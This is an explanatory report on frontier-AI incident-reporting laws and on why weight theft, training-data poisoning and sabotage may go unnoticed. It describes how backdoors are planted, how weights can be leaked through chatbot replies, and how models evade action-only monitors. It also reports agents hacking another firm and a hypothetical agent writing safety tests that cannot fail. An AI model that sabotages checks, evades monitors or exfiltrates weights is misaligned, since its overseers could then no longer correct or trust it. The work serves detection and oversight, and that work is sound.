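# Reporting obligations for AI harms that may never be detected

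## Why does a duty to report fail when nobody notices the harm?

An incident-reporting duty legally requires an organisation to tell a public authority about a certain kind of event within a set time. Such duties are common in industries where accidents kill people. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed nine American industries that have reporting systems. Airlines, for example, report certain accidents and collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration, and hospitals report severe incidents to state agencies. Lawmakers have since applied the idea to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. The European Union included a reporting duty in its AI Act of 2024, and California followed in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). In *Trust but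 Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) credit SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that anyone designing a reporting duty must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may send one, and who receives it. Under SB 53, whose reporting section Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public may report too. The report gives the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, in which case it must report to an authority suited to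 the emergency, such as the police. Both deadlines run from discovery, so discovery is part of the trigger, meaning the fact or state of knowledge that makes a report compulsory.

Reports serve two purposes, which Wei and Heim call safety learning and accountability. Engineers and regulators study past failures to prevent new ones, and authorities hold companies responsible for harm. These purposes conflict, because a company that expects a fine for what it discloses has a reason to keep quiet. Mandatory reporting can still work. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari in which mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms dropped unsafe practices. SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later laws, as Singer and colleagues explain. A missing report can therefore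 do damage beyond the single case, because lawmakers who see few incidents may conclude that few occur.

All of this presupposes that the developer noticed something. With frontier AI, some of the most serious events are easy to miss.

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A chatbot's weights are files holding billions of these numbers, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the chatbot without its developer. Weight exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of those files out of the developer's systems by an outsider, an insider or the model itself. If an engineer copies the files to a portable drive and takes it home, the originals remain on the server and the chatbot works as before.

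Training-data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns a behaviour its developer did not intend. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, give the example of the Pravda network, more than 280 websites with ties to Russian military intelligence that seeded AI training data with Kremlin-aligned disinformation. When the media auditor NewsGuard tested ten major chatbots, they repeated the network's narratives 33% of the time. (Even here the mechanism is hard to pin down from outside: a chatbot that searches the web while it answers can repeat a false article it never trained on.)

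Sabotage is deliberate damage by a person or an AI system to a developer's work, models or decisions, and it can look like ordinary error. Suppose a developer asks an AI coding agent to write a safety test, and the agent writes one that no model can fail. A reviewer who notices the problem will probably assume it's a bug, fix it and move on.

### The steps from an event to a report

In the case of the engineer with the drive, the regulator will hear of the theft only if five things happen in turn. The copying has to leave a trace, such as an entry in a server log. Somebody has to look at the log. That person has to recognise that the entry records a theft and not something innocent, such as a routine backup. The theft has to meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. Finally, the developer has to send the report.

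Each step has some probability of succeeding if the steps before it have succeeded. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, because nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers.

| Step | Chance of success | Events remaining, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The event leaves a trace | 0.8 | 80 |
| Somebody looks at the trace | 0.5 | 40 |
| That person recognises it | 0.7 | 28 |
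| The event meets the legal definition | 0.5 | 14 |
| The developer sends the report | 0.8 | 11.2 |

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.112, so the regulator hears of about 11 events in 100, even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

If the legislature raised the penalty for failing to report until every developer complied, the last factor would rise from 0.8 to 1 and the total from 11.2 events to 14. No penalty aimed at that step can do better, because only 14 events ever reach it. Getting somebody to look at every trace would double the original total to 22.4. Perfecting a step with success rate *p* multiplies the result by 1/*p*, so the gain is largest at the step with the lowest success rate, whereas a penalty for silence acts on a step with one of the highest. The penalty may also lead companies to look less. If that lowered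 the second factor from 0.5 to 0.4, the total would return to 11.2 even if every developer complied with the duty to report.

An average also hides differences in the culprits' skill. If the hundred events are 50 clumsy thefts and 50 careful ones, all the clumsy thefts might leave a trace, but only 30 of the careful ones. If somebody looks at half the traces of each kind, they might recognise 24 of the 25 clumsy thefts and 4 of the 15 careful ones. The totals match the table at each of these steps, but after the last two steps the regulator would hear of nearly 10 clumsy thefts and fewer than 2 careful ones. If careful thieves are also more dangerous, which seems likely, the reports mostly cover the incidents that matter less.

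The looking and recognising steps seem weak in practice, though it is hard to say how weak. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers' automated monitors can raise so many alerts that the people sorting real incidents from false ones struggle to keep up. It also cites an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. That figure covers only incidents that somebody caught. The events at issue here are probably caught less often than service failures, because customers have every reason to complain when their service breaks, but the theft of a copy of the weights doesn't inconvenience them.

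The legal definition also excludes some events that the developer knows about. Sidhu and colleagues quote the Californian wording, under which exfiltration of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Some narrowing is deliberate, because a regulator cannot read a report on every glitch. But in one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a duty to report only severe harm misses most of the incidents that could offer lessons.

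Companies can also exploit a law's definitions to avoid reporting. Some American states once exempted encrypted data from their breach notification rules, and Kesari found that companies then did not disclose breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### Three silences that look the same

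When a developer does not report a harm, the regulator cannot tell from the silence alone whether the developer did not know about it, could have known but did not look, or knew and said nothing.

Of the 100 invented events, 20 left no trace and another 12 left one that somebody examined and misread. Counting all 32 as honest ignorance is fair, if a little generous. Another 40 left a trace that nobody examined, so the developer knew nothing about 72 of the events. Of the 28 it recognised, 14 fell outside the definition of a reportable incident, so its silence about them was lawful. In fewer than 3 cases, the developer knew of a reportable incident and broke the law by withholding it.

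The distinction matters because the three cases need very different remedies. Honest ignorance calls for better instruments, and punishing it achieves nothing. Concealment calls for penalties and for protection of employees who speak up. Failure to look is harder to address because the developer can truthfully deny knowledge, and since SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, a developer that discovers nothing has missed no deadline. To hold that developer responsible, the law needs something like constructive knowledge, the doctrine that treats an organisation as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed.

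Events of 2026 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company missed an incident or knew about it and did not disclose it. That summer, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with safeguards too weak to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms, and that these "had not been previously discovered or disclosed". The speed suggests that the evidence was already in company records and nobody had gone through it, but "discovered or disclosed" leaves open the possibility that some firms had known all along.

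The OpenAI case was public by September, but SB 53 still did not apply to it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Better detection would not have brought the case under the law.

California has since accused OpenAI of deliberate silence. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state sued in November 2026, alleging that the company failed to stop its agents from hacking the AI company Hugging Face and deceived the public about the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". No court has ruled on these allegations. The state got this far by opening an investigation and issuing subpoenas,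 and a regulator that waits for reports has much less to go on. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI was arguing for a stronger federal law and had reason to stress the gap, but its objection is sound when a company stays silent, because all three sources depend on somebody having already noticed the event.

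### Who sees the event and who sees the harm

Even a developer that investigates thoroughly and reports honestly may not know whether it has anything to report. Gomez and colleagues tested ten documented AI incidents against criteria for when an incident needs an international response, and called one pattern they found "detection asymmetry". They argue that for most types of AI incident, almost only the developer can see the early signs, and it has the least institutional incentive to report them. The developer cannot see whether serious harm followed, while hospitals, police forces and foreign governments may see the harm but not the event that caused it.

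Weight theft is the clearest case. A developer might find a suspicious transfer in its logs, and eight months later criminals in another country might use the copied model in an attack that injures people. Investigators there would have victims and some malicious code, but no reason to connect either to a server log in California, and the developer would not know about the victims. If the legal definition of a reportable incident requires injury, the developer cannot establish that it was met. The people who know about the injury have no duty to report it and don't know that weights were stolen.

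Gomez and colleagues also point to the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out the shooting. The example does not meet the paper's own criteria, since AI had no part in causing the attack, but it does show that a company can have a warning sign without knowing what will follow.

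Gomez and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to report because they hold the information and have little reason to volunteer it. The argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but a company can hold evidence for years without anyone reading it. A duty to report gives the state what the developer already knows, so it does not reveal harms that the developer has not noticed.

The asymmetry also does not hold for every kind of event. French government analysts, journalists and NewsGuard's auditors pieced together the Russian influence campaign that included the Pravda network. Most incidents in that campaign produced no meaningful signal in any developer's systems, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers would have missed the pattern even if they had shared their data perfectly. With poisoning, outsiders may see the material being planted while the developer sees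 nothing. More broadly, Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and businesses that build on a model, so that no single organisation sees them all.

For weight theft, Gomez and colleagues propose a suitable remedy, which is to require developers to report the exfiltration itself, without waiting for proof of injury, whenever they cannot confirm that they have contained the copy. They acknowledge that their test set was small and involved judgement calls, but the argument for this remedy does not depend on it. In the invented set of 100 events, a definition that covered every recognised event would raise the number of reports from 11 to 22, the same increase as examining every trace would bring. The broader definition would not affect the 72 events that no one at the developer knows about.

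## What traces do stolen weights, poisoned training data and sabotage leave?

Weight theft, data poisoning and sabotage leave different kinds of evidence, which vary widely in how long they last and how conclusively they can show what happened.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies model weights leaves the original files in place, so an investigator has to work from records of who opened them and what data left the developer's network.

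The size of the weight files can make theft easier to detect. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending that over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives a security team a fair chance to notice the unusual outbound traffic. At 10 gigabits a second, it takes 13 minutes. A thief might also take a compressed copy. In a report on securing weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, advised developers to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per parameter, which would halve both transfer times. A thief could also carry a terabyte out of the building on a portable drive, which would create no outbound traffic.

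RAND's report is dated in a fast-moving field, but it is still a useful guide to the records a developer might keep. It drew on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and set out five levels of security. At the lowest level, a company logs which account opened the weights and when. At the next, it records every sensitive interaction in a store that staff can add to but not edit. Even at that level, RAND expected that researchers might have untracked copies on other servers, and it asked companies either to block such copies or to search for them regularly. If a thief takes one of those copies, the log for the main store will not show the theft.

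The third level would stop staff from reading the weights directly. RAND noted that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) fails this standard because it gives users full access. If a company's researchers load the weights every day, a log entry showing that somebody loaded them is weak evidence of theft.

RAND also suggested capping how much data can leave a server that holds the weights, for example at 400 kilobytes an hour. That is about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a 1-terabyte model would take nearly 300 years to leak. A cap also improves the evidence, because any large transfer then breaks a rule that the company can monitor. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some thought it very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

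A cap that tight would shut down the servers that answer customers, because they send out text all day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls such a server and hides pieces of the weights in a chatbot's ordinary replies. The proposed defence is to check the replies on a separate, trusted server. A chatbot generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. A trusted server that has the prompt, the reply and the seed can therefore work out which token the model should have chosen at each point. In the experiments, small rounding differences left the choice open for only about 2% of tokens. An attacker has to change tokens to hide data in the replies, and most changes produce a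 mismatch.

The team tested four open models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a thief who stayed below the alarm threshold could use less than 0.5% of the replies' capacity to carry information. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events wrongly flagged, was below 1%. At that capacity, stealing a 1-terabyte model undetected through a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The tested models were much smaller than frontier models, and the method does not address theft by an engineer who copies the weights to a portable drive.

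An alarm from this system would not confirm a theft either, because the check flags any departure from the expected output, including one caused by a software fault. Rinberg and colleagues count that as a benefit because it helps engineers find bugs, but a developer would have to investigate an alarm before deciding whether it had a theft to report.

False alarms also add up. If a detector wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 and the service sends 10 million replies a day, staff face 1,000 false alarms daily. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that a company can check after every reply. However long the test runs, the chance of even one false alarm stays below a level the company sets in advance. In trials on four models, the test caught many simulated thefts quickly, but after 250 replies it had still missed some that leaked only a few hundredths of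 a bit per token. Stealing a whole model at that rate could take too long to be worthwhile, but a small secret, such as an encryption key, could still get out.

The developer holds the access logs, and its cloud provider may hold some of the traffic records. Detailed network records are bulky, and companies often delete them within months. RAND wrote that most advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years, which would be longer than many logs are kept. But the study it cites is mainly about how long software flaws stay secret, so it only weakly supports the claim about intruders.

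The best proof that a model's weights were stolen is the stolen copy. By 2024, RAND knew of one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In both, the copy had appeared online. A thief who runs the model privately leaves no such proof. A suspiciously similar chatbot doesn't prove theft either, because its makers may have trained it on the original model's answers, a practice called distillation, without having the weights.

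### Poisoned training data

Poisoning leaves evidence in the training data, which contains the planted documents, and in the finished model's behaviour. Much of the research concerns backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret phrase or other cue. Without the cue the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss a backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained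 the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of a scrap of ordinary text, a secret phrase and then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor in models of every size they tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. The same was true in smaller experiments, including one in which they fine-tuned an existing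 chatbot (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger phrase was present. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold in that experiment made little difference.

The poisoned documents would be hard to find by searching the training data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or roughly one in every 620,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. If all the documents in the training set were of similar length, a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

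The study has important limits. Its largest model was small by the standards of frontier developers, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The team put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have passed a developer's filters. It also didn't test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a safe assistant, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The evidence in a model can therefore fade, and a developer that deletes old versions may lose it.

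The planted documents can disappear as well, because whoever posted them can take them down. The developer's stored dataset may then be the only copy. If it survives and the developer suspects the right documents, testing them would probably take fairly little compute. Since 250 documents worked on both the smallest and the largest models, the developer could train one small model with the suspect documents and another without them. Comparing the two would confirm the documents' effect, but not who wrote them or why.

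### Can an auditor find a backdoor in the finished model?

If nobody knows which documents to suspect, an auditor might examine the model itself, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases this cannot reveal a backdoor. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company builds in a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by altering a few minor digits.

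Call the honestly trained classifier *h* and the backdoored one *h\**. A test *A* examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges that there is a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *A*, the difference

|Pr[*A*(*h\**) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the classifier, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. In practice, any test that the auditor could afford to run would flag an honest classifier about as often as a backdoored one.

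The proof comes in two versions. In the first, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A dishonest trainer can then put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. In the second version, the auditor also has the weights and training data, but the proof covers only certain simple training methods, such as random Fourier features and one that uses a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the correct data and follows the prescribed procedure, cheating only in the choice of random numbers. This version assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices (for random Fourier features) or find a hidden cluster in a random graph (for the neural network).

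The theorem does not show that ordinary models contain backdoors, or that an auditor with the weights of a modern chatbot could never find one. It also assumes that the culprit controls the training. Someone who can only plant documents on the web has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing defences look for their statistical traces. To guard against a dishonest trainer, they suggest verifying the training process, for example by having the client supply the random numbers it uses. Records of how a company trained a model may therefore be more useful to an investigator than the model itself.

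Experiments on language models are more encouraging, at least when the auditor has good access. Marks and colleagues (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to conceal this aim, then asked four teams who did not know the aim to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its replies, did not. Four teams are too few to give a success rate, but the results suggest that access matters.

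In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They built 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right.

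The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best set of tools. With those tools, a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the agent, and the target model continued them as plain text, without the usual conversation format. This method requires more access than the public normally gets, but not access to the weights. Tools that examined or altered the target model's internal workings helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or hurt performance on harder ones.

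In one respect, the 58% makes the agent look better than it is. A real auditor who submits ten guesses doesn't know which of them is right, or whether the model is hiding anything at all. Every model in the benchmark was hiding something, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. None of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, which all three successful teams in Marks and colleagues' study had.

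*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a newer audit method that looks better still. It requires the weights, because the auditor retrains the model while adjusting only a limited number of its parameters. The method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested, but the researchers had started with 13 and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and much more often than an unmodified model. The result therefore covers only models that readily show their hidden behaviour when given a relevant prompt.

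Taylor (2026), a researcher at AISI, writes in an informal introduction to the institute's report *Loss of Oversight* that isolated backdoors are usually much harder to catch than other kinds of bad behaviour. So although the audits show that investigators can often find a broad hidden tendency, they are much weaker evidence that investigators could find a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase.

### Sabotage

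Sabotage often leaves plenty of evidence of the act itself. Software teams normally keep a record of every change to their code, including who made it and when, and that record can last for years. If an AI agent wrote a safety test that no model could fail, the test would stay on file, but the record would not show why the agent wrote it that way.

Suppose an agent sabotages one in every 1,000 safety tests it writes, and honest mistakes spoil 2% of the others in the same way. In 100,000 tests, the agent spoils 100 deliberately and 1,998 by accident. Fewer than 5% of the spoiled tests are sabotage, so a reviewer who assumes each one is an honest mistake will be right about 95% of the time. If a better agent made honest mistakes in only 0.1% of its tests but sabotaged just as many, about half of the spoiled tests would be deliberate. So if two agents sabotage equally often, an error from the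 more reliable one is more likely to be deliberate.

To go further, an investigator needs evidence of intent. A human saboteur may leave messages, payments or a pattern of unusual access. With an AI agent, the developer can run the same model in the same situation many times. If it spoils 30% of the tests that could delay its own release and 2% of all others, the difference is probably not due to chance. But an accident of training could produce the same pattern without any plan. A clean result would not rule out sabotage, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI's *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit organisations, warns that this behaviour already threatens the validity of some audits.

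A developer's own assessment shows how indirect the evidence can be. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4, then one of the company's leading models, would take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged it very low but not negligible, based on the model's behaviour in tests, the limits of its abilities and the company's safeguards. METR, an independent evaluator, saw additional evidence and agreed about the level of risk but questioned some of the arguments. The conclusion depends partly on the model's inability to carry out complex sabotage reliably without detection, and models have since become much more capable.

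The most useful evidence of an AI agent's intent is its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they act. If an agent writes that it will weaken a test so that a model can pass, that is strong evidence of deliberate sabotage. *Loss of Oversight* calls this text the most informative signal now available for monitoring. Monitoring actions alone works when the harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as deleting a company's backups, but it works badly for a faulty safety test, which looks the same whether or not the fault was deliberate.

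That evidence is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports results from AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what that reasoning contains when instructed to change it. In a simulated exercise where a monitor saw only the models' actions, recent models got past it more often than earlier ones had. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

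None of this shows that models are committing sabotage. AISI was testing what models can do, often under instruction, and monitors still catch a good deal. But incident reporting is difficult because a developer may have complete records of an agent's actions and no record of the reasoning that would distinguish sabotage from a mistake. Methods that read a model's internal workings might eventually reveal that reasoning, but *Loss of Oversight* describes the more advanced ones as too immature for broad use where safety depends on them.

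Better monitors would help, but developers need to be honest about what those monitors might miss. When AISI counted how often models cheated in its evaluations, it revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. It still called the results lower bounds because the monitor might have missed some cases. Cheating on a test with explicit rules is probably easier to recognise than sabotage, so a developer's count of detected sabotage should be treated with at least as much caution.

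Nobody has measured how often investigators confirm each of the three harms, so the ranking below is a judgement. Weight theft comes first, as the easiest to confirm, because investigators with good logs can do so without establishing a motive. The order would change in some cases. For instance, a theft by portable drive could be harder to confirm than a clumsy poisoning attempt.

| Rank | Harm | Main evidence and who holds it | How long it lasts | What would confirm it |
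|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confirmable) | Weight theft | Access logs and outbound traffic records, held by the developer and its cloud provider | Until someone deletes the logs, often within months | A record of the full transfer to an outsider, or the stolen copy itself |
| 2 | Training-data poisoning | The dataset and the model, held by the developer; sometimes the original web pages, held by outsiders | As long as the developer keeps the dataset and old versions of the model | Suspect documents that produce the same behaviour in a newly trained model |
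| 3 (least confirmable) | Sabotage | Code history, action logs and written reasoning, held by the developer or by a business using the agent | Often years for code; for reasoning, only as long as someone stores it | A written plan or, for a person, a confession; a repeated pattern of errors is only suggestive |

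## How often do ordinary computer intrusions go unnoticed?

Security firms and governments have long studied break-ins at ordinary organisations. Their work is relevant to AI developers because a thief who wants model weights will often have to break into a company network first. However, most of the published figures cover only detected break-ins.

### The intrusions that investigators know about

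Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates breaches for the organisations that suffer them. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. The median time between an intruder's entry and discovery, known as dwell time, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

In 52% of cases, the organisation found the first evidence of the intrusion. Outsiders such as the police or a security company alerted the organisation in 34%. In the other 14%, the attacker announced the break-in, typically with a ransom note. The median dwell time was 9 days when organisations discovered the intruder themselves, 25 days when outsiders told them and 7 days when the attacker did.

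Many of those notes come from ransomware gangs, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Ransomware cases, including failed attempts, made up 13% of Mandiant's investigations. According to the shorter executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the attacker broke the news in 44% of ransomware cases, while 41% of victims noticed for themselves and 15% heard from outsiders. A successful ransomware attack is hard to miss in any case, because the victim's files stop opening. Stolen weights keep working, and a foreign government or a rival company that wants to use them has every reason to keep quiet. (A criminal might threaten to publish them. Extortion over stolen data featured in 10% of Mandiant's cases.)

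Ransomware makes detection look better than it is, mainly by affecting which intrusions get into the data. Suppose that 100 intrusions consist of 20 ransomware attacks and 80 quiet thefts, and that the victims discover every ransomware attack but only half of the thefts. The overall detection rate is then 60%, but the rate for thefts is only 50%. Ransomware also makes up a third of the discovered cases, though it was only a fifth of all the intrusions. The effect on the median time to discovery is smaller. Leaving out the cases that attackers announced would probably raise it by only a few days, since victims who discovered the intrusion themselves were nearly as quick.

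Intruders who try to stay hidden last much longer before they are caught. Median dwell time was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get jobs at foreign companies and earn money for the regime. Several of these workers went undetected for more than a year. They are a better comparison for the theft of AI model weights than ransomware gangs, because their employers give them access to internal systems. Malicious insiders accounted for 6% of the intrusions whose entry route Mandiant could identify, and most of these insiders were North Korean IT workers. Mandiant also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their passwords.

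Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden access tool that spies install on network equipment, went undetected for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so in a typical BRICKSTORM case the record of the break-in was gone about ten months before anyone looked for it. Some intruders also wipe the logs themselves. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the post announcing the findings, adds that network devices have so little storage that investigators may struggle to confirm an attacker was ever there. Finding nothing on such a device is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

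Only 6% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data lasted more than a year, which makes RAND's claim that most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years look doubtful. But intruders who can stay hidden for years are the least likely to appear in the data.

It is hard to tell from dwell time whether organisations are getting better at detection, because the median also depends on which kinds of intrusion are found. In 2011 the median was 416 days, and only 6% of victims discovered the intrusion themselves. Some of the improvement since then must be real, but a wave of fast, easily noticed crime would have lowered the median even if companies had become no better at catching spies. Better detection can also raise the median, as when a company starts looking harder and finds a spy who arrived two years ago. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to long-running espionage and North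 Korean cases.

### What happens to the median if some intrusions are never found?

Suppose victims discover 60 of 100 intrusions, with a median dwell time of 14 days for those 60, and never discover the other 40. If all 100 are ranked by time to discovery, the undiscovered 40 come last. The median for all 100 is then at about the 50th case, which is 50/60, or 83%, of the way through the discovered ones.

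In Mandiant's data, victims learned of 61.6% of the discovered intrusions within 30 days and 88.3% within six months. If 40% of all intrusions went undiscovered, the true median time to discovery would be the 83rd percentile of the discovered intrusions, which lies between one and six months. That would be at least twice the published median and might be ten times as long.

The same calculation works for any detection rate *d* above one half. The true median is the 0.5/*d* quantile of the discovered cases, so it rises quickly as *d* falls.

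| Share of intrusions discovered | Position of the true median among discovered cases | Dwell time at that position in Mandiant's data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th percentile | 14 days |
| 90% | 56th percentile | 8 to 30 days |
| 80% | 63rd percentile | Just over a month |
| 60% | 83rd percentile | 1 to 6 months |
| 55% | 91st percentile | 6 months to a year |
| Below 50% | None | Most intrusions are never discovered |

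Mandiant's data don't show which row is correct. Its cases also aren't a random sample of discovered intrusions. Companies tend to call in outside investigators when a breach is serious, so the data probably omit many small intrusions that a company's own staff dealt with in an hour. If so, 14 days is too long for discovered intrusions in general. It is still too short for intrusions as a whole, because the data leave out those that were never discovered.

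Surveys can't count intrusions that nobody noticed. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, but the survey covers only incidents that organisations identified and were willing to disclose. A business that monitors nothing can honestly report no breaches, and will look safer than a competitor with a good security team.

### Comparing two lists

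Biologists have a similar problem when they count wild animals. One solution, called capture-recapture, is to catch some, mark them, let them go and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch presumably included about 40% of the population. According to *On the Versatility of Capture-Recapture Modeling*, the mathematician Laplace used the same reasoning in 1786 to estimate the population of France.

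For computer intrusions, two lists of cases take the place of the two catches. Say the police know of 40 intrusions, a security firm knows of 30, and 12 are on both lists. The police know of 12 of the firm's 30 cases, or 40%. If they also know of 40% of all intrusions, the total is 40/0.4 = 100. Written as a formula,

*N* = *M* × *n* / *m* = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100,

where *M* and *n* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of cases on both. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different intrusions, so 42 are missing from both.

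This assumes that the police are as likely to know about one of the firm's cases as about any other intrusion. But the police and the firm probably both hear mostly about noisy cases, the ones that crash systems or come with a ransom note. The invented figures below have the same totals as before, but noisy cases are more likely than quiet ones to reach either list.

| | Noisy | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
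| Intrusions that happened | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| On the police list | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| On the firm's list | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| On both | 11 | 1 | 12 |

An analyst who saw only the totals would again estimate 100 intrusions, but there were 140. Of these, 82 were on neither list, almost double the estimate of 42, and 63 of the 82 were quiet.

Applying the formula to each kind of case separately gives the right totals here, with 30 × 22 / 11 = 60 noisy intrusions and 10 × 8 / 1 = 80 quiet ones. But the second figure depends on a single case that happened to be on both lists. With two shared cases the estimate would have been 40, and with none the formula would have given no answer.

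The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the police hear mainly from small businesses and the security firm works mainly for large ones, because few cases will then be on both lists. It also happens if the two describe the same attack so differently that nobody matches the records.

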